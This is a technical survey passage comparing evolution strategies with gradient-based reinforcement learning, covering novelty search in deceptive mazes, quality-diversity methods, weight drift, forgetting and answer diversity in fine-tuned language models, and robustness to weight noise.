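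Random search over the same strengths scored 84.2% on GSM8K, higher than GRPO with LoRA. A win on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence for a particular evolutionary method, as is a win on some Atari games. On harder maths problems, random search scored 63.6%, CMA-ES 70.6%, and augmented random search, the simple ES that had done well on walking robots, 75.4%.

ESSA's greatest advantage is speed on many GPUs. On 128 GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached a target accuracy 7.8 times faster than GRPO with LoRA. Each step took 236 seconds instead of 361, and ESSA also needed fewer steps. Both methods spent about 188 seconds per step generating answers, but ESSA generated 32,768 and GRPO 4,096. GRPO used a fixed batch of 512 problems, which left many GPUs underused. Korotyshova and colleagues did not try larger batches, so GRPO might have been faster with better settings.

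ESSA can also run on models with weights rounded to 4 bits. The rounding lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the 32-billion-weight model. It also let each GPU hold a complete copy of a 72-billion-weight model, which GRPO had to split across four GPUs. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 44.7% for ESSA and 44.5% for GRPO.

ESSA's speed advantage depends on rewards being quick to calculate. In the instruction-following experiment, ESSA scored about 1.8 million answers, compared with 123,000 for GRPO. If another large model had to judge each answer, the extra scoring could take longer than the backward passes that ESSA avoids.

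### Can an evolution strategy replace pretraining?

The fine-tuning results depend on a model that can already write sensible text and sometimes solve the task. If every copy fails every problem, all the rewards are equal and the ES learns nothing. ESSA works best when the model has also been fine-tuned on worked examples, and Korotyshova and colleagues state that it is not a method for pretraining.

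Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model from random weights with EGGROLL. The model had six layers, each 256 units wide, used only 8-bit integers, and learned to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 copies of the model per update, its test loss reached 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and pure guessing scores 8. A transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58.

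The evolved model needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also favoured it because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, rather than a better optimizer such as Adam, and with batches of only 16 text sequences. Both models were very weak, since modern language models score below 1 bit per byte. With a population of only two copies, the ES did much worse on the same data. Pretraining even this small model took a far larger population than is needed to adapt a pretrained one.

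## Do evolved agents settle on different behaviour in the same task?

Evolved and gradient-trained agents have sometimes settled on clearly different behaviour in the same game or robot task. One likely reason is that the methods add noise in different places. Some evolved agents have also escaped dead ends that trapped other agents, but this seems to come mostly from rewarding new behaviour, which gradient methods can also do.

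### Staying put in Centipede and Breakout

Milano and Nolfi compared the OpenAI ES with PPO because they considered these the most similar members of the two families. Both methods learn from fresh attempts instead of stored experience, and both use the Adam optimizer. The researchers trained five players with each method on two Atari games and recorded where on the screen the players spent their time.

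In Centipede, the player moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at a centipede coming down. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In both games, the ES players moved to one spot and mostly stayed there. The PPO players moved around, and in Breakout they learned to intercept the ball from different positions.

Staying put earned a very high score in Centipede, so the ES did better there. PPO did better in Breakout, where staying put is a poor strategy. The ES players in Breakout were stuck in a local optimum, because small changes to a player that stands still do not make it chase the ball. This fits the OpenAI ES's very low score on Breakout in 2017.

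Milano and Nolfi attribute the difference to where each method adds noise. Behaviour that depends on holding an exact position works only if the player's actions are reliable. PPO's random actions keep moving the player out of position, so it has to learn to play from many positions. Evolution strategies alter the network's weights instead, and a network with altered weights can still hold a position perfectly.

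Their conclusion that simple strategies of this kind are unavailable to PPO is probably too strong. PPO's noise usually shrinks during training, and a PPO player could in principle learn to press the same button almost every time. More likely, the noise makes such a strategy hard to discover. Their Atari settings for PPO also included a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which would discourage standing still.

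Another possible cause is that randomly altered Atari networks tend to press a single button, which would also leave a player in one place. This is less likely because Milano and Nolfi used virtual batch normalization, which reduces this tendency.

To test how an ES copes with action noise, they trained simulated robots in three ways:

- With no action noise.
- With slight noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.01.
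- With PPO-style noise, which started with a standard deviation close to 1 and could change during training.

Slight noise significantly improved the results for the hopper and the humanoid but made no significant difference for the walker. PPO-style noise made the results significantly worse for all three robots.

So an ES can learn behaviour that survives small errors in its actions, but not large ones. The test does not show that action noise caused the difference on Atari, because it used only robots. A more direct test would train an ES on Centipede with PPO-style action noise, and PPO with very little, to see whether they swapped strategies.

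Salimans and colleagues also found that the simulated humanoid learned a wide variety of gaits with their ES, including walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO. They took this as a sign that ES explores differently, but did not test whether noise in the weights was the reason.

### Late, rare and deceptive rewards

Evolutionary and gradient-based methods may also behave differently when the reward gives little guidance. Milano and Nolfi write that evolutionary methods do not suffer from sparse rewards. This is true when rewards are only late, but not when they are so rare that no copy of the agent ever earns any.

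A deceptive reward is a different problem, in which the agent gets plenty of reward but improving its score leads it away from the solution. Suppose a robot in a maze earns more reward as its straight-line distance to the exit shrinks. It will drive into a dead end next to the exit and stay there, because to reach the exit it would first have to move further away.

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found that evolution based on fitness alone typically explored only a narrow range of behaviour and settled too early. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. They proposed novelty search, which ignores the objective and selects agents for new behaviour. In their maze and two-legged walking tasks, it did significantly better than evolution towards the objective.

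### How novelty search works

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what an agent did. In a maze, this can be the position where the robot ended up. Such and colleagues added novelty search to their GA as follows:

1. Each robot drives for 400 steps, and the program records its final position.
2. The program measures the squared distance from that position to the final positions of the other robots in the population and of earlier robots in an archive.
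3. The robot's novelty is the average of the 25 smallest distances.
4. The 61 most novel networks become the parents of the next 20,000.
5. Each network has a 1% chance of having its final position added to the archive.

For example, suppose the program used two neighbours instead of 25. A robot whose nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 units away would have a novelty of (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. A robot alone in a corner, with neighbours 5 and 6 units away, would have a novelty of (5² + 6²)/2 = 30.5. As more robots reach that corner, ending there earns a lower novelty score, and the search starts to favour robots that end up elsewhere.

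The archive records where the search has already been. Without it, a population could cycle between two areas, each of which would seem new again after the robots had left. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that a badly chosen limit on the archive can cause the same cycling.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that searching for new behaviour is often much easier than trying every possible network, because many different networks produce the same behaviour. For example, countless sets of weights make a robot drive into the same wall, and after the first few, the rest are no longer novel. But the paper adds that novelty search works poorly when there are too many possible behaviours.

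The result also depends on which description a person chooses, which *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticises. In a maze, the final position is a very helpful choice because the goal is itself a position, so a search that keeps reaching new positions should eventually find it.

### The Image Hard Maze

Such and colleagues tested novelty search on a maze with two deceptive dead ends, Trap 1 and Trap 2. Earlier versions gave the robot a few distance sensors, and networks with tens of connections could solve them. In the new version, the Image Hard Maze, a network with over four million weights received an 84-by-84-pixel image of the maze from above and controlled the robot's speed and rotation.

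Every method that optimised for reward failed to find the goal. The GA and DQN got stuck in Trap 2. A2C often visited Trap 2 early in training but later settled in a different part of the maze, for reasons Such and colleagues could not explain. The GA with novelty search explored the whole maze and found the goal.

The ES did significantly worse than the GA, although both were trained on the same reward. In eight of its ten runs, the ES got stuck near Trap 1, apparently because it could not learn to get through a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues think smoothing caused this, because copies that hit the corridor's walls lower the average score. A GA needs only one copy to get through. The two ES runs that passed the corridor ended in Trap 2.

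Such and colleagues compared a GA that selects for novelty with two gradient methods, DQN and A2C, that used only their standard exploration. They acknowledge that better exploration might have let DQN and A2C match novelty search.

### Adding novelty to an evolution strategy

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built novelty search into the OpenAI ES. Instead of weighting each copy's noise by its reward alone, they used this weight:

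w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty

The three versions differ in how they set w, the weight on reward. NS-ES sets w to 0 and ignores the reward. NSR-ES sets w to one half, after converting rewards and novelties to ranks so that neither dominates. NSRA-ES starts with w at 1, lowers it when the score stops improving, and raises it again once progress resumes. In the humanoid experiments, each version kept five central networks and usually updated one of the more novel ones.

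Their first test used the simulated humanoid and described its behaviour by its final position. They changed the reward so that walking in any direction counted. NS-ES consistently learned to walk without using the reward, because a humanoid that falls over cannot reach new places. It still scored lower than the ordinary ES, partly because novelty does not measure wasted energy or hard impacts.

They then rewarded only forward movement and put a three-sided enclosure in front of the humanoid. The ordinary ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. NS-ES avoided getting stuck but made slow progress, and NSR-ES scored higher. NSRA-ES, which did best, walked into the enclosure at first, then gave novelty more weight until it got out.

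On 12 Atari games, behaviour was represented by the contents of the game's memory at every step, although the networks saw only the screen. The table shows median scores for five of the games and includes two gradient methods with extra exploration: Noisy DQN, which adds noise to its weights, and A3C+, which gives a bonus for reaching rarely seen situations.

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | Noisy DQN | A3C+ |
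|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 753 | 507 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 2,282 | 2,274 |
| Q\*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 15,545 | 15,805 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 6,920 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 143 |

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. The ordinary ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish until the air ran out. Surfacing means fewer points at first but allows a much longer game. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, and NSR-ES also learned to shoot well. NSRA-ES stayed at the bottom because it changed w too slowly. When Conti and colleagues let it adjust w every 10 updates instead of every 50, it did as well as NSR-ES.

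Novelty alone beat the ordinary ES on only two of the 12 games, while NSRA-ES, the adaptive mixture, beat it on eight. But Noisy DQN and A3C+ each beat all four versions of the ES on five games, using about a tenth as many frames. One of those games was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare and every ES scored zero. Evolved agents therefore have no general advantage over gradient methods that also explore.

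### Is it evolution or the novelty objective?

Conti and colleagues expected that combining novelty search with policy gradients would be fairly simple. Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2020) tried something close to this in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*. At every step, their algorithm, QD-PG, gives a robot a novelty reward equal to the sum of its distances to the nearest positions in an archive of places that other robots have visited. It then trains the network on this reward by backpropagation.

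QD-PG keeps one part of evolution, a selection method called MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best network found for each cell. It repeatedly copies networks from random cells, changes the copies and scores them. It keeps a changed copy if the cell for that copy's behaviour is empty or the copy scores higher than the network already there. QD-PG updates half the copies to increase reward and half to increase novelty.

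QD-PG was tested on Ant-Maze, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze with a deceptive reward. The robot solves the task if it comes within 10 units of the goal. QD-PG and the gradient methods without an evolutionary part had 100 million steps.

| Method | How it changes the networks | Closest distance to goal | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Gradient of reward | 35 | Failed |
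| RND | Gradient of reward plus a bonus for unfamiliar states | 31 | Failed |
| NSR-ES | ES, reward and novelty | 26 | Failed |
| NSRA-ES | ES, reward and novelty | 2 | 21 billion |
| QD-PG | Gradients of reward and novelty, with selection | 1 | 84 million |

QD-PG needed about 250 times fewer steps than NSRA-ES, partly because it can learn from each of the 3,000 steps in an episode.

An older algorithm, PGA-MAP-Elites, is more similar to QD-PG. It also keeps the best network in each cell and updates half the copies by the gradient of the reward, but it changes the rest by random mutation instead of a novelty gradient. It got no closer than 18 units. The novelty gradient therefore seems to have helped, though QD-PG also trains its critics differently and has fewer cells.

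Escaping a deceptive reward clearly does not require random mutation. It might require selection, which QD-PG still uses. But selection was not enough, because QD-PG got no closer than 59 units with only reward updates or only novelty updates. The RND results also show that adding an exploration bonus to a gradient method does not guarantee success. Pierrot and colleagues ran each experiment only five times, and QD-PG sometimes had trouble starting to learn.

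Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the same diversity measure to an ES and to TD3. They describe each network by the actions it takes in a sample of situations, so nobody has to design a description for each task. They then measure how much of the space of behaviours the whole group covers. For two networks, this is

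1 − k²

where k is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The measure is zero if the networks behave identically. For larger groups, it is also zero if any two members are identical, however different the others are. An average distance could still be large in that case.

In a simple task, a point had to go around a wall to reach a goal. The ordinary ES and NSR-ES typically got stuck at the wall, but the ES with the new measure got past it in all ten runs. With TD3 on the humanoid, the new measure raised the median score of the best agent from 5,727 to 6,091. Five TD3 agents without it reached 5,654, so having several agents did not alone raise the score. The task is mildly deceptive because a humanoid can earn about 5,000 points by standing still.

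Reinforcement learning has also adopted the central calculation of novelty search. *Never Give Up* (2020) rewards an agent for reaching situations far from their nearest neighbours in a memory of the current episode. The gain from novelty search therefore comes mainly from what it rewards, and agents can also be trained on that reward without evolution.

### Finding many behaviours at once

Some researchers want a collection of good but different behaviours so that, for example, a robot with a damaged leg can switch to another gait. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues compared four evolutionary methods with four gradient-based ones on seven maze and walking tasks. Each method trained for two hours on one GPU, with five runs per task.

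The evolutionary methods were versions of MAP-Elites, two of which also used policy gradients. The gradient-based methods train one network with an extra input, a code for the skill it should perform. In DIAYN, for example, a second network predicts the code from the situations the agent reaches. The agent receives a reward when the prediction is right, so it learns to behave recognisably differently for each code. Chalumeau and colleagues also added the normal task reward.

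Chalumeau and colleagues measured diversity by dividing behaviour into 1,024 cells and adding up the best score in each cell. An evolutionary method came first on all seven tasks. The measure is biased towards evolutionary methods, because it resembles the way MAP-Elites works and two of the evolutionary methods trained with the same behaviour descriptions that it uses. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers saved the networks that the gradient-based methods produced during training. The two evolutionary methods that learned their own descriptions also did well, so the bias probably does not explain the whole result.

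Gradient-based methods more often produced the best single behaviour. The table shows the highest median score reached by any method in each group.

| Task | Gradient-based | Evolution with policy gradients | Evolution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,710 | 1,450 | 505 |
| Walker | 1,220 or less | 1,220 | 687 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,130 | 1,750 | 1,230 |
| Four-legged robot with a trap | 1,280 | 977 | 405 |

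Evolution alone was far behind on all four tasks, so it found many different behaviours that were individually weak.

Chalumeau and colleagues then changed gravity or weakened a leg and picked each method's best existing behaviour, without retraining. For changes of less than 50%, evolution with policy gradients did about as well as the gradient-based methods, and evolution alone did worse. An evolutionary method was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. At a quarter of normal gravity, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its score, while the gradient-based methods lost at least 60%.

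In a final test, a controller was trained with PPO to get the half-cheetah over a row of hurdles by choosing a previously learned behaviour every ten steps. It could consistently jump several hurdles only with behaviours from two of the eight methods, PGA-MAP-Elites and DIAYN with the task reward. These two did about equally well, although DIAYN uses no evolution.

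## Do evolved and gradient-trained language models differ in their weights, memory and range of answers?

Language models trained with an evolution strategy (ES) and with GRPO differ greatly in their weights, even when they score about the same. Most of the extra change under ES is random drift that hardly affects performance on the trained task. This drift can damage older skills, though larger populations mostly prevent this. ES-trained models tend to solve more problems when given many attempts, while GRPO-trained models usually do better with one.

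### How far the weights move

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on four tasks in a row. After each task they measured the straight-line distance between the current weights and the original ones.

| After training on | ES | GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Maths | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

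ES changed nearly every weight, while GRPO left about 88% of them within 0.00001 of their starting values. The two methods' weight changes were also almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them was between 0.0001 and 0.0003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Hoy and colleagues explain the large distance by splitting each ES update into a signal, which improves the task, and random drift in directions that do not affect the task. As described earlier, each update moves the weights sideways by about α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights. These sideways movements are unrelated from one update to the next, so their squares add up. After T updates, the expected squared distance is

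α²Td/N

For the first task, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was about 4 billion and N was 30. The formula gives 7,500, whose square root is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After all four tasks, T was 400, which gives a square root of about 173, and the measured distance was 173.00.

This formula does not include the rewards, so ES would move the weights just as far with random scores. The distance therefore does not measure how much the model has learned. Z-scoring also keeps the updates at full length when there is little left to learn, because it rescales even tiny differences between the copies' scores to the same spread. GRPO's weights, in contrast, stopped moving away from their starting point within about 50 steps.

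Hoy and colleagues checked the formula over 500 updates on Qwen3-4B and on a Llama model with three billion weights. The squared distance grew linearly on both models, within 4% of the predicted rate. The main exceptions were small sets of weights that rescale the signals inside the network. For many of these, the distance grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as it would if changing them further lowered the score.

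The formula also explains why studies report such different ratios, since a smaller step size, fewer updates or a larger population reduces the drift. Abdi and colleagues found that ES moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, and Ba and colleagues found about 41 to 44 times.

### A straight line between the two models

Two networks can reach the same score by unrelated means. One common test is to mix their weights in different proportions:

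(1 − a) θ_ES + a θ_GRPO

If accuracy collapses partway between the two solutions, a region of bad networks separates them. Hoy and colleagues tried a = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found no collapse. The mixed models scored close to or above a straight line between the scores of the two original models.

This result fits the drift account, since removing part of a change that has no effect should do no harm. It is weaker evidence that the two models work the same way internally, because both started from the same pretrained model and stayed fairly close to it, which makes a smooth path between them more likely.

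Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model's weights in the direction of each method's overall change. Accuracy rose to its trained level within a very short distance in GRPO's direction, then fell quickly. It rose gradually over a much longer distance in the ES direction. Moving in the ES direction lowered scores on tests of other skills about as much as moving the same distance in a random direction. GRPO's direction lowered them more per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the weights only a hundredth as far as ES did.

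### Do only the largest changes matter?

To find which of the weight changes made by ES were useful, Ba and colleagues undid every change smaller than a threshold and tested the model again. A threshold of 0.0015 undid between 78% and 93% of the changes, depending on the model, but accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. They conclude that the gains depend on a small set of larger changes.

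Random drift also produces mostly small changes, in almost the same pattern, so their small size is not evidence for special weights. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008, 79% would be smaller than 0.001 and 94% would be smaller than 0.0015. Ba and colleagues measured 79% and 92% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The drift formula predicts a standard deviation of α√(T/N), or about 0.0007 with their settings.

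The test still shows that the model can do without most of the changes. To show that the largest changes matter more than others, researchers would have to keep an equal number of randomly chosen changes and compare the results.

Ba and colleagues also found that the largest ES changes were mainly in the rescaling weights and in the attention layers, which pass information between words. GRPO's largest changes were in the parts of the network where words enter or where the model chooses the next word. The methods may therefore adapt different parts of the network, although a large change in a weight does not necessarily have a large effect.

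### Does an evolution strategy forget more?

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to ES making much larger and more widespread changes to the weights, but they tested only one model, one training task and one older skill.

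Hoy and colleagues got a more mixed result when they tested their model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Test | Original model | After four tasks, ES | After four tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The MMLU score fell after every task under ES but held up under GRPO. GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the original model in this experiment, so such a penalty cannot explain the difference. But the ES runs used about 3.7 times as much computation as the GRPO runs.

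The changes sometimes helped. Under ES, chemistry accuracy rose from 63% to about 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry, while training on one task with GRPO did little to improve the others.

Hoy and colleagues measured how widely each training stage changed the model's behaviour, using the KL divergence between its output probabilities before and after the stage. Training on Countdown produced a divergence on Countdown itself of 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO. ES had larger effects on other tasks. For example, training on maths shifted the chemistry answers by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. On average, the shift on other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task under ES and 23% under GRPO. But they ran each method only three times, and the 53% figure had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

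Ba and colleagues dispute that ES causes broad forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. Average single-answer accuracy on those tasks rose by 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points for two models and fell by 0.5 for the third. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a training set of 200 problems, far fewer than GSM8K has.

However, their experiment also had much less drift. With the step size of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues recommended, 500 updates would move each weight by about 0.002, three times as far as in the GSM8K runs. The difference in forgetting could therefore come from the number of problems or the drift.

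Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, separated these two explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 200 Countdown problems each time but varied the population size. They also tried anchoring, which pulls the weights back towards their original values θ₀ after each update. In its simplest form, the pull is

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

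where λ sets its strength. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The last two columns cover six other tasks.

| Method | Countdown | Other tasks, average | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES, N = 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 | 4.7 |
| ES, N = 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| ES, N = 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 | 1.8 |
| ES, N = 30, anchored as above | +43.8 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
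| ES, N = 30, anchored with a constant pull | +44.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Increasing the number of copies from 30 to 128 nearly removed the forgetting, even though the training problems stayed the same and Countdown accuracy rose slightly. Overfitting to a small training set is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Drift explains the result better, because the extra copies should halve how far the weights move, and Schweighofer and colleagues measured a reduction of about half.

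Anchoring takes much less computation than a larger population and added only 1% to 2% to the running time. With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.0005, each pull removes 0.5% of the distance from the original weights. The drift stops growing at about the level 100 ordinary updates would produce.

Results also varied a lot between runs with 30 copies. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by an average of 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0. In one run, accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and then recovered completely. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore describe the effect as drift in performance rather than permanent forgetting. Random movement can undo damage as well as cause it, but recovery is unreliable because the expected distance from the original weights keeps growing.

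GRPO can also cause forgetting. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained models on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, those trained with GRPO lost considerable accuracy on other tasks, mainly GSM8K, while those trained with ES showed no marked loss on average. Across a range of models and tasks, however, the median change in older skills was −2.5 points for ES with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO. This supports the original finding that the usual ES settings cause more forgetting, but the gap depends on settings that are easy to change.

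How far the weights move also doesn't reliably predict forgetting on its own. With larger populations or anchoring, the ES models' weights still moved more than ten times as far as the GRPO model's, but ES and GRPO shifted output probabilities on the other tasks by similar amounts.

Schweighofer and colleagues work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company with a commercial interest in evolution strategies. In a press release, Cognizant (2026) promoted the method to businesses as a simpler, lower-cost alternative to standard fine-tuning. But the team's main result fits the drift formula, which came from university researchers.

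### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that samples its words at random can give a different answer each time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model has the better pass@1, 50% to 40%. With 32 answers per problem, the first model still solves only one problem, while the second almost certainly solves both.

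Pass@k matters most when a program can check the answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, because the user can then keep the correct one. To estimate it, researchers usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k answers includes at least one of these:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

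Ba and colleagues found that GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more, but ES had the higher pass@32 on all four models. The first three rows below are averages over six tasks after training on GSM8K, and the last is an average over four maths tests after training on harder maths.

| Model | Original, pass@32 | GRPO, pass@32 | ES, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
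| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

Testing the first three models on six tasks gives 18 comparisons with the original model. GRPO was worse than the original on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of them, compared with 5 for ES. Most of the differences were small, so ES mainly preserved the original model's range of answers.

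Pass@32 can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions, where 32 random guesses will almost certainly include the right answer. Two of the six tasks were multiple choice. Without them, ES still beats GRPO on all three models, by one to three points.

*Beyond the Best Guess* extends the comparison to models with up to 32 billion weights. Six Qwen models showed a similar pattern on GSM8K. RL typically did better with one attempt, the two methods did equally well with two, and ES did better with more. With enough attempts, the original Qwen2.5 models also did better than their RL versions, but not better than their ES versions.

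The researchers trained the larger models with ES on a harder set of maths problems and compared them with RL models that other groups had released. The ES models again had higher pass@k, though differences in how the groups trained their models may have contributed.

The paper also counts the problems that each version of one Qwen model with seven billion weights gained or lost compared with the original.

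| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

These counts are evidence against the objection that ES keeps more variety only because it has learned less. A model that had barely changed would gain few problems as well as lose few, but ES gained more than RL on all three tests. The objection applies more to the results of Ba and colleagues, where ES improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. A fairer test would stop both methods at the same pass@1 and then compare their pass@k.

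Variety can also help when no program can check the answers. When the models answered each question many times and the most common answer was chosen, ES overtook RL as the number of answers grew. With this voting, the RL model did worse than the original model on two of the three tests. On more than a quarter of the problems it no longer got right, it gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

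### Why GRPO narrows the answers

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. It is zero if the model always gives the same output. When Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, its entropy on a set of hard science questions fell substantially under GRPO, a drop researchers call entropy collapse, and changed little under ES.

GRPO can narrow a model's range of answers even when several answers are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by another 1% of the time. A group of eight answers includes the rarer method only about 8% of the time. GRPO therefore keeps strengthening the common method, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare method's probability tends to shrink. That does no harm on this problem, but the rare method may be the only one that works on another.

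*Beyond the Best Guess* attributes the wider range of ES to its preference for weights that still work after random changes. Ba and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the mixture of models in an ES population. If copies of the model solve a problem with different probabilities pᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

When N different copies of a model each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is never lower than it is for N attempts by a single model with the same average success rate. For two copies that succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the chance is 91%, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time. But training ends with one central model, not the population of copies. The proof that the central model keeps the advantage assumes that it succeeds about as often as a mixture of the copies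 that gives more weight to the better ones.

A simpler reason may be how the models choose their words during training. In Qiu and colleagues' method, each copy of the model always picks the most probable word, so once it produces the correct answer, making that answer more probable doesn't increase the reward. GRPO samples its words, so it can keep increasing the reward by making wrong or unusual answers rarer. If this is the cause, an ES that sampled its answers during training should lose more variety.

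Researchers have also modified reinforcement learning to try to prevent the collapse. Some versions penalise KL divergence from the original model, and others regularly reset the model used for that comparison. Others relax the clipping limit so that rare but successful answers can gain probability faster. Vector Policy Optimization trains a model to produce a varied set of good answers, which raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. The comparisons above use GRPO and released RL models, so they don't show whether ES would beat a method designed for variety.

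Ba and colleagues also tried splitting the training between ES and GRPO. On the harder maths, ES followed by GRPO reached a pass@32 of 79.2%, higher than either method alone, and kept most of GRPO's gain in single-answer accuracy. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same order reached only 76.5%, lower than either method alone.

*Beyond the Best Guess* comes entirely from Cognizant's AI lab. Ba and colleagues, who work at universities and at Huawei, found the same advantage at large k, which makes the result more credible.

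### The same solution plus noise?

The measured weight changes do not fit the simplest version of this idea, in which ES makes the same change as GRPO plus random drift. After training on Countdown, the weight change had a length of 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for ES. If the ES change had contained the whole GRPO change, the cosine between them would have been about 1/87, or 0.011. Hoy and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller.

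The overlap is still larger than chance. Two random directions among four billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, and the measured value is about six times as large. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the cosine would be about 0.00016 if only around 100 directions mattered for the task, but that number is a rough guess.

The overlap may be small because much of GRPO's own change is also unnecessary. In the simple model of a plain slope, 100 ES updates move the weights uphill by at most 0.075, far less than GRPO's 1.00, yet the ES and GRPO models scored about the same on Countdown. The two methods may also have found partly different ways to improve, which is plausible because many different changes near a pretrained model's weights can improve performance on the same task.

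On current evidence, evolved and gradient-trained models seem to be similar solutions with different side effects, not fundamentally different kinds. Random drift in the weights accounts for nearly all of the distance and probably most of the forgetting. The evolved models' wider range of answers is the strongest sign of a real difference in behaviour, but it may come from how GRPO samples and rewards answers, or from the drift if random changes to the weights make answers more varied.

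Researchers could test the role of drift by adding random noise with a length of 87 to the GRPO model's weights. If the altered model stayed as accurate on Countdown, lost some older skills and gave more varied answers, noise would explain most of the differences between the GRPO model and the evolved one.

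## Are evolved networks more robust to damage and noise?

Networks trained by an evolution strategy (ES) are sometimes more robust to random changes in their weights, especially if they were trained with large noise. There is little evidence that they are more robust to noisy inputs. Nobody seems to have tested them against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

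A network that tolerates changes to its weights should still work after rounding, the removal of some weights, or further training. One that tolerates input noise can work with a poor camera. Resisting adversarial examples is harder than tolerating random noise, because an attacker looks for the most harmful change.

### Flat and sharp regions

An ES maximises the average score of its perturbed copies, so it should tend towards flat regions, where small weight changes hardly affect the score, rather than sharp ones. Lehman and colleagues showed how this depends on σ in their two-weight landscapes.

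In one landscape, the score rises along a ridge that steadily narrows. Finite differences followed the ridge to the end. An ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its copies fell off the sides further along. It got further with smaller values of σ.

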